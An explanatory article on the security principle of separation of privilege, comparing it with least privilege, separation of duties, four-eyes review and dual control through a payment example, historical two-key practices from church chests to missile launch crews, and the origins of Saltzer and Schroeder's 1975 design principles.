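# Separation of privilege, and how it differs from least privilege, separation of duties, four-eyes review and dual control

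## Five controls compared on a single payment

Separation of privilege is a security design principle under which a system allows a protected act only when it receives two or more separate keys, so that no single accident, deception or dishonest person can bring the act about. A safe-deposit box, for example, opens only with both the customer's key and the bank's key. *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) lists separation of privilege among eight principles for protecting information in computers. Bankers used it long before then, and designers of AI safeguards now invoke it too.

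Least privilege, separation of duties, four-eyes review and dual control all resemble separation of privilege, and even professionals mix them up. An analyst at Securosis, a security research firm, once admitted that many of the recommendations in a talk they had prepared on separation of duties were really about least privilege. The talk's sponsor noticed the mistake.

In these definitions, a privilege is permission to perform a particular act on a particular thing, such as paying one supplier from one account. A key is anything a system requires before it allows an act, such as a metal key, a password, a signature, or a program's approval.

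### One payment under five rules

Suppose a company owes a supplier $80,000 for a delivery of steel. A clerk enters the invoice into the company's payment software, somebody orders the payment, and the bank sends the money. The company could apply any one of the five controls to this process.

Least privilege means that each person or program holds only the privileges its job needs. Here the clerk's account can reach only the suppliers she looks after, and it can commit no more than $100,000 a day, because their bills never come to more than that. Least privilege doesn't require a second person, so the clerk can still do everything alone within those limits.

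Separation of duties divides the steps of a task so that no one person can complete all of them. Under the company's rule, whoever enters an invoice cannot pay it, so the clerk enters this one and a payments officer pays it. The *SoD* glossary entry from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) gives the example that a person who authorizes a paycheck should not also be able to prepare it.

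Under four-eyes review, a second person checks the first person's work before it takes effect. A manager opens the payment, compares the $80,000 with the invoice and the order, and releases or rejects it.

Dual control requires two people to take part in one act that neither can perform alone. Two treasury officers each enter their own credential, and the software sends the money only after it has both. The PCI Security Standards Council, which sets security standards for payment cards, defines dual control in *Dual Control* as two or more entities, usually people, acting together so that no single person can access the protected material. Banks often use the term more loosely. HomeTrust Bank's *Dual Controls Reduce Risk Of Corporate Fraud*, advice for business customers, uses it for a procedure in which one person initiates a payment and another approves it, which is closer to separation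 of duties with a review at the end.

Under separation of privilege, the software releases this payment only when two separate keys are used. If two officers hold the keys, the rule is the same as dual control. But a program can hold one of them. For example, a payments officer approves the $80,000, and a matching program adds its approval only if the amount agrees with the purchase order and the warehouse has recorded the delivery. One person can even hold both keys. Microsoft's *Security principle*, an article on database security, gives the example of a login that requires both a password and the user's phone. It uses the term "separation of duties" only for arrangements that involve different people.

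Dual control is therefore one way to implement separation of privilege. Four-eyes review can be another, but only if the software refuses to send the money without the manager's approval. If the review is only an office custom, a single authorization is still enough to send the payment.

### What each rule does when something goes wrong

Four of the ways an $80,000 payment can go wrong show clearly how the rules differ. Somebody could type $800,000 by mistake. A thief could obtain the password of one person who handles the payment. A crooked supplier could bribe the clerk to put through an $80,000 invoice for steel that never arrived. Two of the people who handle the payment could agree to steal the money together. The table shows the effect of each rule when it is the only one in force. For separation of privilege, it assumes the version that uses the officer and the matching program.

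| Control | Mistyped amount | Stolen password | Bribed clerk | Two people colluding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Least privilege | Blocks $800,000 as over the limit; lets $90,000 through | Thief can pay, but only the clerk's suppliers and up to $100,000 a day | No effect: the false invoice is within her limits | Loss stays within the pair's combined limits |
| Separation of duties | Little effect, unless the payer happens to notice | Thief can enter an invoice or pay one, not both | Clerk cannot pay it, but a colleague may do so in good faith | Fails if the pair covers both steps |
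| Four-eyes review | Catches it if the manager reads with care | Payment waits for a manager, who may spot it | Catches it only if the manager checks the delivery | Fails if the manager is one of the pair |
| Dual control | No effect if the officers only enter credentials | Stops it: the thief has one credential of two | No effect if both officers trust the invoice | Fails if the pair are the two officers |
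| Separation of privilege | Stops it: the amount does not match the order | Stops it, unless the password also gives control of the program | Stops it, unless the clerk can falsify the delivery record | Stops it, unless the pair can deceive or alter the program |

In the table, least privilege is useless against the bribed clerk but still does some good against a conspiracy, where most of the other controls fail. It caps a loss, whoever causes it, while the other four change who is able to cause it. The bribed clerk uses privileges that her job requires, so trimming her account would not have removed them. Two conspirators with limits of $100,000 each can take at most $200,000 in a day.

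A cap does little unless it is close to the customer's real needs. PayRecs, a vendor of payment software, gives the example of a customer whose payments normally stay under $50,000 and whose limit is $75,000. A thief who takes over an account there cannot send $500,000, whatever other controls the customer has. The vendor also warns that limits go out of date and recommends reviewing them at least once a year.

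Four-eyes review should work best against typing errors, since the second reader is there to find errors. In April 2024, Citigroup credited a customer's account with $81 trillion instead of $280 (Lake, 2025, *Citigroup's $81 trillion mistake is a warning*). According to Reuters' *Citigroup mistakenly credits customer account with $81 trillion* (2025), which relayed a Financial Times account, a payments employee and a second official assigned to check the transaction both missed the error. A third employee noticed it an hour and a half after processing, and the bank reversed the entry some hours later. No money left Citigroup. In a statement that The Independent reprinted, the bank said that a payment of that size could not have gone out, and that its detective controls, which are checks that run after the event, found the mistake promptly. By the bank's account, then, a limit would have blocked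 the payment, and a later check caught the error that the reviewer missed. One incident doesn't establish how often reviewers fail, but it shows that a second reviewer can miss even an enormous error.

Dual control does even worse against the typing error if the officers think their job is to enter a credential. Definitions differ on whether they must do more. NIST's definition of *dual authorization* requires each person to be able to detect an incorrect or unauthorized procedure. The payment-card definition requires joint action and shared responsibility, but not this ability. A company that wants its two officers to catch errors can have them work independently. Pedersen (2017), in *Two-Person Control*, a review for Sandia National Laboratories, describes a research system by Potter, Bellovin and Nieh in which two computer administrators must each make the same change before it takes effect.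 When the researchers asked users to plant a hidden way into the system, no two users planted the same one, so the system detected them all. For the steel payment, both officers would type in the amount from the invoice and the software would compare the two figures. An officer who clicks "approve" beneath a number already on the screen provides much less protection.

The bribed clerk exposes a weakness in separation of duties that its advocates tend to overlook. Missouri Office of Administration's *Separation of Duties*, a state standard, argues that a wrongdoer would have to collude with at least one other user. That is true only if the other user would refuse a false invoice. The payments officer who sees a properly entered invoice from a familiar supplier may pay it without knowing it is false, and deceiving a colleague is easier and safer than corrupting one. Dividing the steps helps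 here only if the officer checks something the clerk does not control, such as the warehouse's record.

Commerce Bank's *Strengthening Controls Around ACH and Wire Payments* recommends that businesses require at least two people to approve bank transfers, and that they confirm any change of payment instructions by calling a phone number they already know, not the one in the request. The call matters as much as the second approver because, without it, both approvers could be relying on the same forged instructions.

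A second key is most clearly useful when a password has been stolen. The Texas Department of Banking describes thieves who steal online banking passwords and other valid credentials, then send money to accounts they control. The bank's computer accepts the payment because the password is correct. Requiring a second officer's credential stops the theft, provided that the thief cannot steal both in the same way. If the two officers share a computer, one piece of malware on it may capture both credentials. Hibernia Bank's list of protections for business accounts includes dual authorization "through different access devices", which guards against this.

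### How common collusion is

Collusion between the parties can defeat all four rules that depend on a second party, as the standards acknowledge. The US government's catalogue of security controls, reproduced in STIG Viewer's *Separation of Duties*, claims only that separation of duties reduces the risk of "malevolent activity without collusion".

*Occupational Fraud 2026* (2026), a report by the Association of Certified Fraud Examiners (ACFE), covers 2,402 cases of employees defrauding their employers that ACFE members investigated between January 2024 and September 2025. Two or more people colluded in 49% of the cases. The median loss was $55,000 with one perpetrator, $125,000 with two, and $324,000 with three or more. ACFE suggests that groups cause larger losses partly because they can get around controls together.

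These figures cover only frauds that happened and were investigated. They leave out thefts that a second key prevented, so you can't tell from them how often a two-key rule fails. Losses also varied greatly by rank, with a median of $475,000 for owners and executives and $50,000 for ordinary employees, so part of the gap between lone thieves and groups may come from who joins the groups. Many of the accomplices held no key. Other employees made up 48% of accomplices, and vendors made up 29%. A clerk who conspires with a supplier is the bribed clerk in the table, and a second key inside the company can still stop her.

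Two key holders can also fail together without colluding. Pedersen recounts the December 2004 robbery of the Northern Bank in Belfast, in which a gang threatened the families of two officials who both held keys to the vault. The two men let the robbers in after closing time, and the gang left with £26.5 million. Separate keys gave no protection because the gang coerced both holders.

Requiring a second party also slows work down. The US catalogue's entry on dual authorization, reproduced in G5 Cyber Security's *NIST SP 800-53*, includes a warning to weigh the risk of the control where an immediate response is necessary. A reader of the Securosis post similarly objected that separation is a deliberate barrier to getting everyday work done, and that most tasks should stay with one person. Companies usually deal with this by setting a threshold. A company might let the clerk pay bills of a few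 hundred dollars within her limits and require two officers for the $80,000 payment.

### Six questions for classifying a safeguard

A safeguard's name is a poor guide to what it does, as the banks' use of "dual control" shows. Six questions about how it works are more useful.

1. Does the rule limit what one party holds, or how many parties an act needs? Only least privilege does the former. In CERIAS's *Confusion of Separation of Privilege and Least Privilege*, a post from a security research center at Purdue University, separation of privilege breaks up a single privilege among independent people or components, all of which must agree. Logically it is an "and". Taking privileges away from the clerk adds no "and" to anything.

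2. Does it govern one act or the steps of a task? Two officers who release a payment perform one act jointly. A clerk who enters an invoice and an officer who pays it perform two acts, each of them alone. The boundary is less firm in the literature than this makes it sound, since the NIST glossary counts the two-person rule as one form of separation of duties, the "dynamic" form that a system enforces at the moment of access.

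3. Can one compromised party still finish? If so, the act has only one key, however many people are involved. The Securosis analyst applied this test to the monitoring of database administrators and concluded that it is not separation of duties, because the administrator can still complete the whole task. In PayRecs' *Protecting Your Payments from Fraud and Scams*, some users have permission to approve their own payments. They still go through two steps, creating and approving, but a thief with one such user's password can do both.

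4. Must the second party act beforehand, or does it check afterwards? Citigroup could reverse its entry because the money had only moved between two of its own ledger accounts. A stolen transfer is another matter. The FFIEC (2016), a council of US banking regulators, warned that thieves in payment networks move funds quickly through several jurisdictions to prevent recovery.

5. Does the second party judge the substance or only turn a key? A manager who compares the invoice with the order judges the substance, and so, within narrow bounds, does the matching program. An officer who types a credential because a colleague has asked for it does not. In FNBO's *Using Dual Control to Help Prevent Payment Fraud*, another bank's advice, a second person checks each request before any money moves, so the name is dual control while the work is four-eyes review.

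6. Can the two parties fail separately? Two passwords on one laptop can fall to one thief, and two approvers who read the same forged invoice can fall to one lie. Different devices and independent sources of information reduce the first two dangers. Against collusion, the US catalogue proposes rotating the people who give the second authorization, so that a dishonest officer cannot count on having the same partner next time.

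## Before 1973: chests, safe-deposit boxes, vaults and missiles that took two people

The two-key rule is centuries older than the computer. In December 1199, Pope Innocent III wrote to archbishops across Western Christendom to raise money for a crusade (translated in Andrea 2008, *Contemporary Sources for the Fourth Crusade*). He ordered an empty chest with three keys for each church. The bishop, the priest of the church and "some religious layman" were each to keep one key.

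### Chests with three locks

Many such chests had a money slot in the lid, so people could put money in without a key, according to Sycamore's *Church Chests*, an article by a furniture restorer who has surveyed more than 200 of them. Taking money out required all three key holders to be present. The priest, who saw the chest every day, could not open it alone, but he could keep it shut by refusing to use his key. A burglar who didn't want to break the wood had to steal keys from three people, and a man with a false story about a needy crusader had to convince all three.

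The chest stayed shut if any keyholder was absent, and the bishop must often have been absent. *Regional Differences in Medieval Chest Construction* (Pickvance, 2020) reports that a 1368 inventory of church goods covered 363 churches in the archdeaconry of Norwich alone. No bishop could travel to each one whenever a priest wanted to empty its chest. Presumably a deputy often carried the bishop's key, which then protected the money only as well as the deputy did. A key could also be lost for good. *Church Chest* (2020), a visitor's page about the church at Hessett in Suffolk, repeats a local story that one of the chest's three keys was lost long ago.

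Innocent didn't explain why he wanted a layman. But in the same letter he taxed the clergy a fortieth of their church income and told them to hand it over in front of the bishop, several men of religion and some laymen, whom he added "as a precaution". He seems to have wanted a witness from outside the clergy because the clergy had the best opportunity to steal. The bishops were to pay crusaders with the help, where possible, of a Templar and a Hospitaller, members of the two great military orders. Returning crusaders had to show a letter proving that they had stayed in the East.

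It is not known whether any of this prevented theft. Andrea notes that no surviving records show how much the tax raised and that returns seem to have been slow and disappointing.

Pickvance lists three orders. Henry II of England required chests for crusade money in 1166, Innocent added the three locks in 1199, and Pope Clement required three-lock alms chests in 1308. Sycamore says Henry's 1166 order required the three keys, as penance for the murder of Thomas Becket, but Becket died in 1170, so Pickvance's chronology is more believable. It is also unclear how many churches obeyed. In the Norwich inventory, only 194 of the 363 churches had any chest, and the clerks who compiled it described none as a chest for money.

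Surviving chests don't settle the question either, because owners often replaced or added locks. In an earlier study of two Sussex chests, Pickvance (2019) concluded that one, from Climping, probably had three locks from the start. But its timber dates from the early fourteenth century, about a hundred years after Innocent's crusade. The other, at Chichester Cathedral, shows no sign of ever having had three.

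The statutes of the collegiate church in Warwick also provided for a chest with three locks, to hold the cash left over each year, the college's common seal and the keys to its document chests. The seal authenticated documents in the college's name, so one person who got hold of it could have bound the college to a sale or a debt. Keeping it in the chest applied the three-key rule to every act that needed the seal.

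### Two keys for the parish register

In 1538, Henry VIII's minister Thomas Cromwell ordered every parish to record weddings, christenings and burials in a register and store it in a coffer with two locks. *Parish Registers pre-1837* (Cusack, 2022) dates the order to 29 September. The order, as worded in Tudor Treasures' *Thomas Cromwell and the Parish Registry*, gave one key to the priest and the other to the churchwardens, the parish's lay officers. The locks protected the record because neither side could secretly alter an entry or remove the book without the other's key.

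Not everyone complied. *The viker of Betrisden*, a collection of complaints about Kent parishes under Henry VIII, includes one against William Quilter, churchwarden of Staple, for failing to provide the chest.

Elizabeth I repeated the order in her injunctions of 1559, which Hanover College reproduces. Under these injunctions, the priest and wardens took the book out every Sunday, the priest wrote up the week's entries in front of at least one warden, and they locked it away again. Whoever caused an omission was fined three shillings and four pence. The warden therefore contributed a key and also watched what the priest did once the coffer was open.

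The same injunctions required an alms chest with a hole in the top and three keys. The priest held one, and the churchwardens, or two other honest men whom the parish appointed each year, held the other two. Laymen now held most of the keys, and the bishop, who had held one under Innocent's arrangement, held none. The laymen still couldn't open the chest without the priest, because it needed every key. Northampton Museums, in its record of a chest from 1400, explains that three locks ensured that nobody opened it alone.

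Once the alms chest was open, its locks could not stop the three key holders from keeping the money instead of giving it to the poor. Elizabeth I's injunctions dealt with this by requiring them to hand out the alms in front of the whole parish, or at least six parishioners.

### The safe-deposit box

Banks and specialist companies began renting safe-deposit boxes to the public in the nineteenth century. Opening a box takes two keys. The renter has one that fits only that box, and the bank has another, often called the guard key, that usually fits many boxes. At the vault, a clerk checks the renter's identity and turns the guard key, and then the renter opens the door with their own key.

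The renter can't open the box without the clerk, and so can't open it when the bank is closed. The clerk can't open it with the guard key alone, so a dishonest clerk would also need the renter's key or a copy of it. A pickpocket who steals a renter's key still has to persuade the clerk that he is the renter, so the bank's key adds little protection if the clerk checks identity carelessly. If the bank secretly kept a duplicate of the renter's key when it rented out the box, it could open the box without the renter knowing. When a renter dies or loses the key, the lock is usually drilled out.

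A safe-deposit box is unusual in that its two keyholders have different interests. The renter doesn't fully trust the bank with the contents, and the bank doesn't trust everyone who turns up with a key. Collusion defeats most two-key rules, but it is nearly pointless here because a renter who conspires with the clerk only gets his own property. He could then falsely claim that the bank had lost it, but that is a different fraud. Only a court can order both keyholders to open the box.

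Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 paper uses safe-deposit boxes and nuclear weapons as examples of separation of privilege, and Smith (2012), looking back at their design principles, gives the same pair as the classic examples. Both need two keys, but the keyholders' interests are quite different in the two cases.

### Vaults, split combinations and internal check

The bank's own cash usually sits behind a door that takes two employees to open. Bankers call this joint custody, since the two share responsibility for what is inside. Some doors have two locks, and each employee has the key or combination to one of them. In the 1980s, American nuclear air-defense units in West Germany kept their release codes in a safe with two tumblers. A sergeant knew one combination and an officer knew the other.

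A cheaper method uses one lock and splits its combination. Suppose the combination has four numbers, each from 0 to 99, which makes 100 million possibilities. One employee memorizes the first two numbers and another memorizes the last two. An outsider would have up to 100 million combinations to try, but either employee would have only 10,000, which a patient person could get through over a few weekends alone in the building. Two complete locks don't have this weakness, and neither does secret sharing, a mathematical method for dividing a secret, which cryptographers published in 1979.

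A bank has to open its vault every morning to do business, even when someone who knows half the combination is absent, so it has to give each half to a deputy as well. Joint custody can then fail by accident, because if the deputy for the first half later covers for a colleague who knows the second, one person has the whole combination. The bank has to change the combination whenever that happens, and it needs a record of who has known each half.

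The two employees also share a boss, a building and procedures. A manager, or someone who imitates one convincingly by phone, can instruct both of them to open the door. A gang that finds out where they both live can force them to, as the Northern Bank robbery showed. Joint custody protects a bank well against one dishonest cashier, but it protects customers much less against the bank itself, since the bank employs both key holders.

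Bookkeepers have another safeguard, called internal check, which divides a task so that one clerk's ordinary work checks another's. One clerk might receive the day's money and bank it, while a second uses the letters that came with the payments to enter them in the customers' accounts. At the end of the day, somebody compares the two totals. Each clerk works alone, without needing a second key or asking permission.

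The first clerk can therefore walk out with the cash at noon, and internal check will reveal the gap only that evening. Joint custody of a vault would stop that theft if the cash were already inside, but it can't detect a false entry in the books, which can be made without opening the vault. A comparison of totals may detect it. Innocent's arrangements had something of both controls. Besides requiring locked chests, he ordered the bishops to report to him, by letter and special envoy, the total that the clergy's tax had raised, so Rome could compare it with the money that later arrived.

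### Two officers and a missile

Strategic Air Command, which controlled the US Air Force's nuclear bombers and land-based missiles, had what its crews called the two-man policy. An Air Force veteran recited it from memory in the *James F. Bond Sr. Interview, 26 February 2005* (2005). Whenever a nuclear weapon or one of its components was out of secure storage, the policy required "not less than two authorized persons". His recollection is weaker evidence than the regulation itself, but it suggests that the policy covered far more than launching, and that a technician alone with a component would have broken it even with no lock or key involved.

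The Air Force built the two-person rule into its launch equipment. The Titan II missile, in service from 1963 to 1987 according to the Titan Missile Museum's *Titan II History*, had a crew of two officers and two enlisted members on 24-hour shifts. According to Business Insider, a launch would have begun with a coded message over the speakers, which the crew members would each write down before comparing copies. If the copies matched, they would check the message against authentication cards from a red safe. They would then set a six-letter code on a wheel with about 17 million possible combinations. The two officers would then turn their launch keys at the same moment, in slots too far apart for one person to reach both.

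The safe also needed two people. According to Blaze, a computer security researcher, it had a combination lock and two padlocks, one belonging to each officer. The Minuteman missile had a similar arrangement. The National Park Service's *EWO Countdown* describes a two-person crew that verified the order and then unlocked a small red safe holding both launch keys.

A lone Titan officer could remove one padlock but get no further. Even if he overpowered his partner and took both launch keys, he couldn't turn them together because the key slots were too far apart. The church chest had no such protection, so a thief with all three keys could open it by himself.

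Two colluding officers could have opened the safe and turned the keys, but they would still have lacked the six-letter code. The code was in effect a third key, which the command outside the silo held and sent with the launch order. Trying all 17 million settings at one every five seconds would have taken more than two and a half years.

Every key holder also had a veto. An officer who refused to turn his key could block a launch that the president had ordered, just as a priest who refused to use his could keep the alms from the poor. The Air Force could not accept a long delay because a key holder was absent, so it kept both officers on site around the clock. *Appendix 4.1 Missile Combat Crew Selection Training and Duties* (University of Arkansas Press, 2016) describes substitutes who filled in when a crew member was ill or had a conflicting commitment.

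In the *William E. Smith Interview, 25 August 2001(b)* (2001), a veteran recalls that when one missile officer had to leave the underground capsule, another officer sat in the doorway and made sure that the one who remained touched nothing. The guards had orders allowing them to use deadly force if the remaining officer tried to launch. U.S. Air Force safety rules from 1994 or later similarly used people to replace a lost safeguard. If a lock combination at an armed launch site became known to the wrong people, or the site's status could no longer be monitored, a two-person team had to guard the site continuously.

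Both Titan officers worked in the same service, under the same superiors and in the same room, so they had no opposing interests. The Air Force relied on screening instead. University of Arkansas Press reports that the Air Force's personnel reliability checks were so strict that commanders lost their jobs over poor results. It also says the two officers normally served as a fixed pair, because practicing together made their work safer and better coordinated.

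Blaze doubts that keeping missile crews together was entirely wise. He thinks it plausible that "groupthink" leaves close co-workers open to the same temptations and irrationalities, which would make the second officer a poorer safeguard against the first. He also acknowledges that launching a missile depends on fast teamwork, and presumes that the Air Force kept crews together for that reason. The advice to rotate the people who give a second authorization is the opposite of this practice. A bank has less reason than the Air Force to keep the same pair together, since two people who barely know each other can open a vault.

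## 1973 to 1975: separation of privilege and least privilege enter computer security

By the early 1970s, companies and universities had to protect information in computers that many people used at once, where an intruder might be a legitimate customer. Saltzer and Schroeder worked on this problem at Project MAC, a research laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology that had built Multics, a shared computer system, with Honeywell. Their 1975 paper extended the two-key rule from vaults and missiles to computers and presented it alongside least privilege.

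Saltzer and Schroeder offered principles because nobody had a reliable method for ruling out security flaws. A designer has to show that no route to unauthorized access exists, and ordinary use doesn't reveal a missing check because users rarely try forbidden things. Testers who deliberately attacked a range of general-purpose systems had always found that a user could write a program to get around the protections.

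### From five principles to eight

Saltzer's *Protection and the Control of Information Sharing in Multics*, published in *Communications of the ACM* in July 1974, has five design principles. His March 1973 draft under the same title has nine, and his conference version, *Protection and Control of Information Sharing in Multics*, has seven. Separation of privilege is not among the five principles listed in *Saltzer Review* (Milnes, 2004), a student's summary of the published article: basing access on permission, checking every time, not relying on obscurity, running with least privilege, and ease of use.

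It had joined the list by 4 October 1974, when Saltzer and Schroeder sent colleagues a draft of their tutorial and asked them to check its many historical credits. The final version appeared in the *Proceedings of the IEEE* in September 1975, and Levchenko's lecture slides *Principles* (2017) reproduce the printed page. Both versions list the same eight principles in the same order, but the credits differ.

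| Principle | What it asks for | Credit in the 1974 draft | Credit in the 1975 paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| (a) Economy of mechanism | A small, simple design | None | None |
| (b) Fail-safe defaults | No access unless a rule grants it | Glaser | Glaser; 1974 article |
| (c) Complete mediation | A check on every access | Anderson | None |
| (d) Open design | Secret keys, not a secret design | Baran | Baran; 1974 article |
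| (e) Separation of privilege | Two keys, where feasible | Needham | Needham |
| (f) Least privilege | No more privileges than the job needs | Edwards | 1974 article |
| (g) Least common mechanism | Little machinery that all users depend on | Popek | Popek |
| (h) Psychological acceptability | Protection that people can easily use correctly | None | 1974 article |

According to a footnote, principles (b), (d), (f) and (h) are revised versions of material in the 1974 article. The footnote is incomplete, since Milnes also found (c) there. But neither the footnote nor Milnes's summary traces separation of privilege (e) to the article, so it was probably new to the list, while least privilege (f) came from the earlier article.

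The draft credits least privilege to "D. Edwards". Saltzer (1973), in *The "Principle of Least Privilege" and Multics*, identifies him as David J. Edwards of the National Security Agency, the US signals intelligence service, and a former member of Project MAC. That note is dated 14 February 1973, but it is number 35 in the laboratory's series and number 11 dates from March 1973, so the true year may be 1974. Saltzer and Schroeder gave no reason for dropping the credit from the printed paper, though they still credited Edwards with the name "Trojan Horse" for a borrowed program that abuses its user's access. Perhaps they thought the footnote was enough.

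### The case for a second key

Under principle (e), a protection mechanism that requires two keys is "more robust and flexible" than one that opens for whoever presents a single key. Saltzer and Schroeder credit Roger Needham, a computer scientist at Cambridge University, with pointing out in 1973 that this observation was relevant to computers, but they cite no publication by him. In a footnote elsewhere in the list, they explain that many important ideas in the field spread by word of mouth or internal memo, and that when an idea came from another field, they credited whoever first saw its use in computer protection. So they credit Needham with applying an old rule to computers, not with inventing it. He also reviewed drafts of the paper, so he could have objected to this credit.

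Their reason for wanting two keys is that, once the mechanism is locked, its owner can physically separate the keys and make different programs, organizations or individuals responsible for them. From then on, no single "accident, deception, or breach of trust" is enough to compromise the information. This protection depends on keeping the keys apart, since one person with both on the same ring could still lose or misuse them together. The separation probably also explains the word "flexible", because the designer can build a lock with two keyholes and leave it to somebody else to decide who gets the keys.

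The paper illustrates the principle with the safe-deposit box and the nuclear weapon, neither of which involves a computer.

The claim that no single deception is enough is too strong, because one forged invoice can fool both key holders. Saltzer and Schroeder don't address this case under principle (e), but they do ask for "independent judgment" later in the paper, when they discuss who may change a file's list of authorized users.

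Saltzer and Schroeder's paragraph on separation of privilege leaves out a drawback of requiring a second key. They divide security violations into unauthorized release of information, unauthorized modification, and denying an authorized user access. A second key makes the first two harder but makes denial easier, because either key holder can block access. The paper describes a similar problem with files whose creators alone control access. If a member of the finance department falls ill, the manager may have no way to give a colleague the budget file.

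### Two keys held by programs

The wording of principle (e) barely changed between the draft and the printed paper, except that the printed paper adds a final sentence stating that systems with "user-extendible protected data types" usually depend on separation of privilege. Such types are new kinds of object that users define, along with the only operations that other people may perform on them.

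The paper's example of such an object is a class's grade record. An instructor wants each student to see their own grades and the class distribution, but not other students' grades. An assistant should be able to enter new grades but not change old ones. Ordinary read and write permissions are too crude for this, because an assistant who can write to the file can change anything in it.

The solution uses capabilities, which are unforgeable electronic tickets that a program presents to the system to prove its right to use something. Saltzer and Schroeder describe an arrangement in which the system demands two of them. For the grade record, it could work like this:

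1. The instructor writes a grade program, and the system gives the program a special capability called a seal, which no other program holds.
2. The grade program creates a record for the class. The system marks the record with the seal and issues a capability for that one record, which the instructor passes to the assistant.
3. The assistant's own software presents the record's capability and tries to open the record directly. The system refuses, because it also wants the seal.
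4. The assistant calls the grade program instead and hands it the record's capability.
5. The grade program presents that capability together with its seal. The system opens the record, and the program adds the new grade without letting the assistant touch the old ones.

Neither capability is enough alone. The assistant has a right to the record but can't look inside it. The grade program has a right to look inside grade records in general but can't open a particular one until somebody gives it that record's capability. The seal works like the bank's key to a safe deposit box, and the record's capability like the renter's key.

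The arrangement protects the record from the assistant better than it protects the assistant from the grade program. Once the program has received the record's capability, it could keep a copy and would then hold both keys. The paper describes a partial remedy, a "copy bit" on each capability that can prevent its recipient from storing it, so that the program would have to request it again next time.

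Most of this explanation was already in the October 1974 draft, some seventy pages after the list of principles. There, Saltzer and Schroeder credited it to a proposal Morris had published in January 1973. In the published version, they added that the idea apparently came from H. Sturgis, and named CAL, at the University of California, and HYDRA, at Carnegie-Mellon University, as systems that implemented it. CAL dates from 1969, so if it had the feature from the start, programmers were using separation of privilege before Needham pointed out its relevance.

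They extended the principle from bankers and officers to two pieces of software by adding the sentence about data types. The assistant's request supplies one key and a program the instructor wrote months earlier supplies the other, so nobody has to approve the assistant's grade.

### Keys, holders or conditions

The paragraph can support at least three readings, because its sentences describe the principle in different ways.

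On the narrowest reading, the principle concerns only the number of keys. The opening sentence compares a mechanism that needs two keys with one that needs a single key, without specifying who holds them. A login that requires one person's password and phone satisfies this reading.

A stricter reading requires two holders. It is based on the next part of the paragraph, which describes making different programs, organizations or individuals responsible for the keys, and on the nuclear example, which requires two different people. Saltzer and Schroeder give two similar examples elsewhere in the paper. In one, a user wants a file to change only if two users agree. In the other, a committee controls a database, and the account that can modify it works only when all the members agree to use it at the same time.

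The two-user file appears in a list of restrictions that standard file permissions can't express, alongside a file that opens only on weekdays between 9:00 and 4:00. A user can enforce these restrictions only by putting a program in charge of the file. For the two-user file, the program would record the first person's proposed change and write it to the file only after the second person agreed. A system that used the two-capability scheme would also require two keys before letting the program in. The two-person rule would therefore depend on a program, and a bug in that program could let one person change the file alone.

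They also suggest a "buddy" system for changing a file's access list, in which a change waits until a second user attempts the same change, much as in the research system that Pedersen describes. In one alternative, a "court order", the change waits for a signal from a designated party. They don't call either arrangement separation of privilege, but a mechanism that enforced them would need two holders.

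The paragraph says that separated keys apply wherever "two or more conditions must be met" before the system should permit access. On the broadest, literal reading, this covers almost every access check. In the paper's standard design for a shared file, the system first checks whether the user's name is on the file's list, then whether that entry permits writing. A thief with one stolen password can satisfy both conditions.

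A second condition counts only if a failure that satisfies one condition leaves the other unmet, because the promised benefit is that no single accident, deception or breach of trust is enough. The weekday rule adds little protection, since a thief can wait until Monday. Two access lists can meet this test, as in a system Saltzer and Schroeder describe that allows access only if both a user's own list and a second list under different control permit it. A department manager could set the second list, so that if an employee carelessly opened a file to the whole company, people the manager had excluded still couldn't open it.

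### Least privilege and the size of the damage

Least privilege limits the privileges each program or person holds. Its wording widened over about two years. In his note on Multics, Saltzer asked only that every program get the least privilege necessary for its job. The 1974 article, as quoted in lecture slides by Seamons (2017), added every "privileged user". The October 1974 draft dropped the word "privileged", so the rule covered every user. The printed paper changed "least amount of privilege" to "least set of privileges", which is easier to check because an auditor can list a person's permissions and ask whether the job needs each one.

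Saltzer and Schroeder say the main purpose of least privilege is to limit the damage from "an accident or error." A faulty program that can write to only one file can still ruin that file, but it can't ruin others.

They also expect unintended uses of privilege to be less likely when fewer privileged programs can affect each other. If someone suspects misuse, there are fewer programs to audit. For example, if 40 programs can write to a payroll file and only three need to, removing the privilege from the other 37 in advance leaves three to audit.

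This was a practical concern in 1975. According to the paper, most operating systems ran an unreasonable amount of software with no protection constraints, for reasons that included "fancied higher efficiency" and historical accident. The essential protection code was so tangled up with the rest that certifying it became impossibly complex.

They make the same point about firewalls, writing that if a mechanism can provide them, least privilege gives "a rationale for where to install" them. They borrowed the word from buildings, where a firewall keeps a fire in one part from spreading to the next. It didn't yet mean a device that filters network traffic. A computer can have many internal barriers, and least privilege is a guide to placing them around what each job needs, though not to building them.

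The paper's designs for logging in show the difference this makes. A system program watches the unused terminals and starts a session when somebody sits down. In the simpler design, a trusted program begins with access to the table of users, checks the password and then opens that user's files. In the improved design, the program watching the terminals can only pass the newcomer to a fixed starting point in the account they name, where another program asks for proof of identity. A bug in the watching program then exposes no user's data, and the paper describes this design as more in keeping with least privilege.

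They compare the principle to the military rule of need-to-know, under which an officer with a high security clearance may read only the secret documents the work requires. Least privilege covers changing, deleting and running things as well as reading them. The paper also applies the principle to people who are entitled to their privileges. A user responsible for valuable information might do unrelated work under a second identity that has no access to it, which protects the information from the user's own mistakes.

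### Neither principle implies the other

A system can satisfy either principle while violating the other. People later confused the two, partly because they are next to each other in the list and both have "privilege" in their names.

Least privilege requires every person and program to hold no privileges beyond those its job needs. Separation of privilege for a protected act requires the system to allow that act only when presented with at least two separate keys.

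Least privilege can hold without separation of privilege. In the paper's airline example, a boarding agent may print the passenger list for the flights he is responsible for. Suppose his job needs this privilege, he holds no others, and his password alone lets him print the list. Then *H(p)* equals *N(p)*, so least privilege holds for him. But the set containing only his password is sufficient, so separation of privilege fails for printing the list.

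Separation of privilege can hold without least privilege. Suppose the committee whose members must all agree before anyone can modify a database has three members, each with a separate key. Every sufficient set then contains three keys, so separation of privilege holds for modifying the database. If each member's account can also read every salary file in the company, which none of their jobs requires, *H(p)* contains something outside *N(p)*, and least privilege fails. Removing that access would restore least privilege without changing the number of keys needed to modify the database.

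Least privilege takes a job as given and doesn't specify which jobs should need two people. In the airline example, the airline could limit the agent's job to requesting the list and make a supervisor responsible for approving it. Under least privilege, he could then not print the list without her approval, but the airline would have added the two-person requirement when it rewrote the job.

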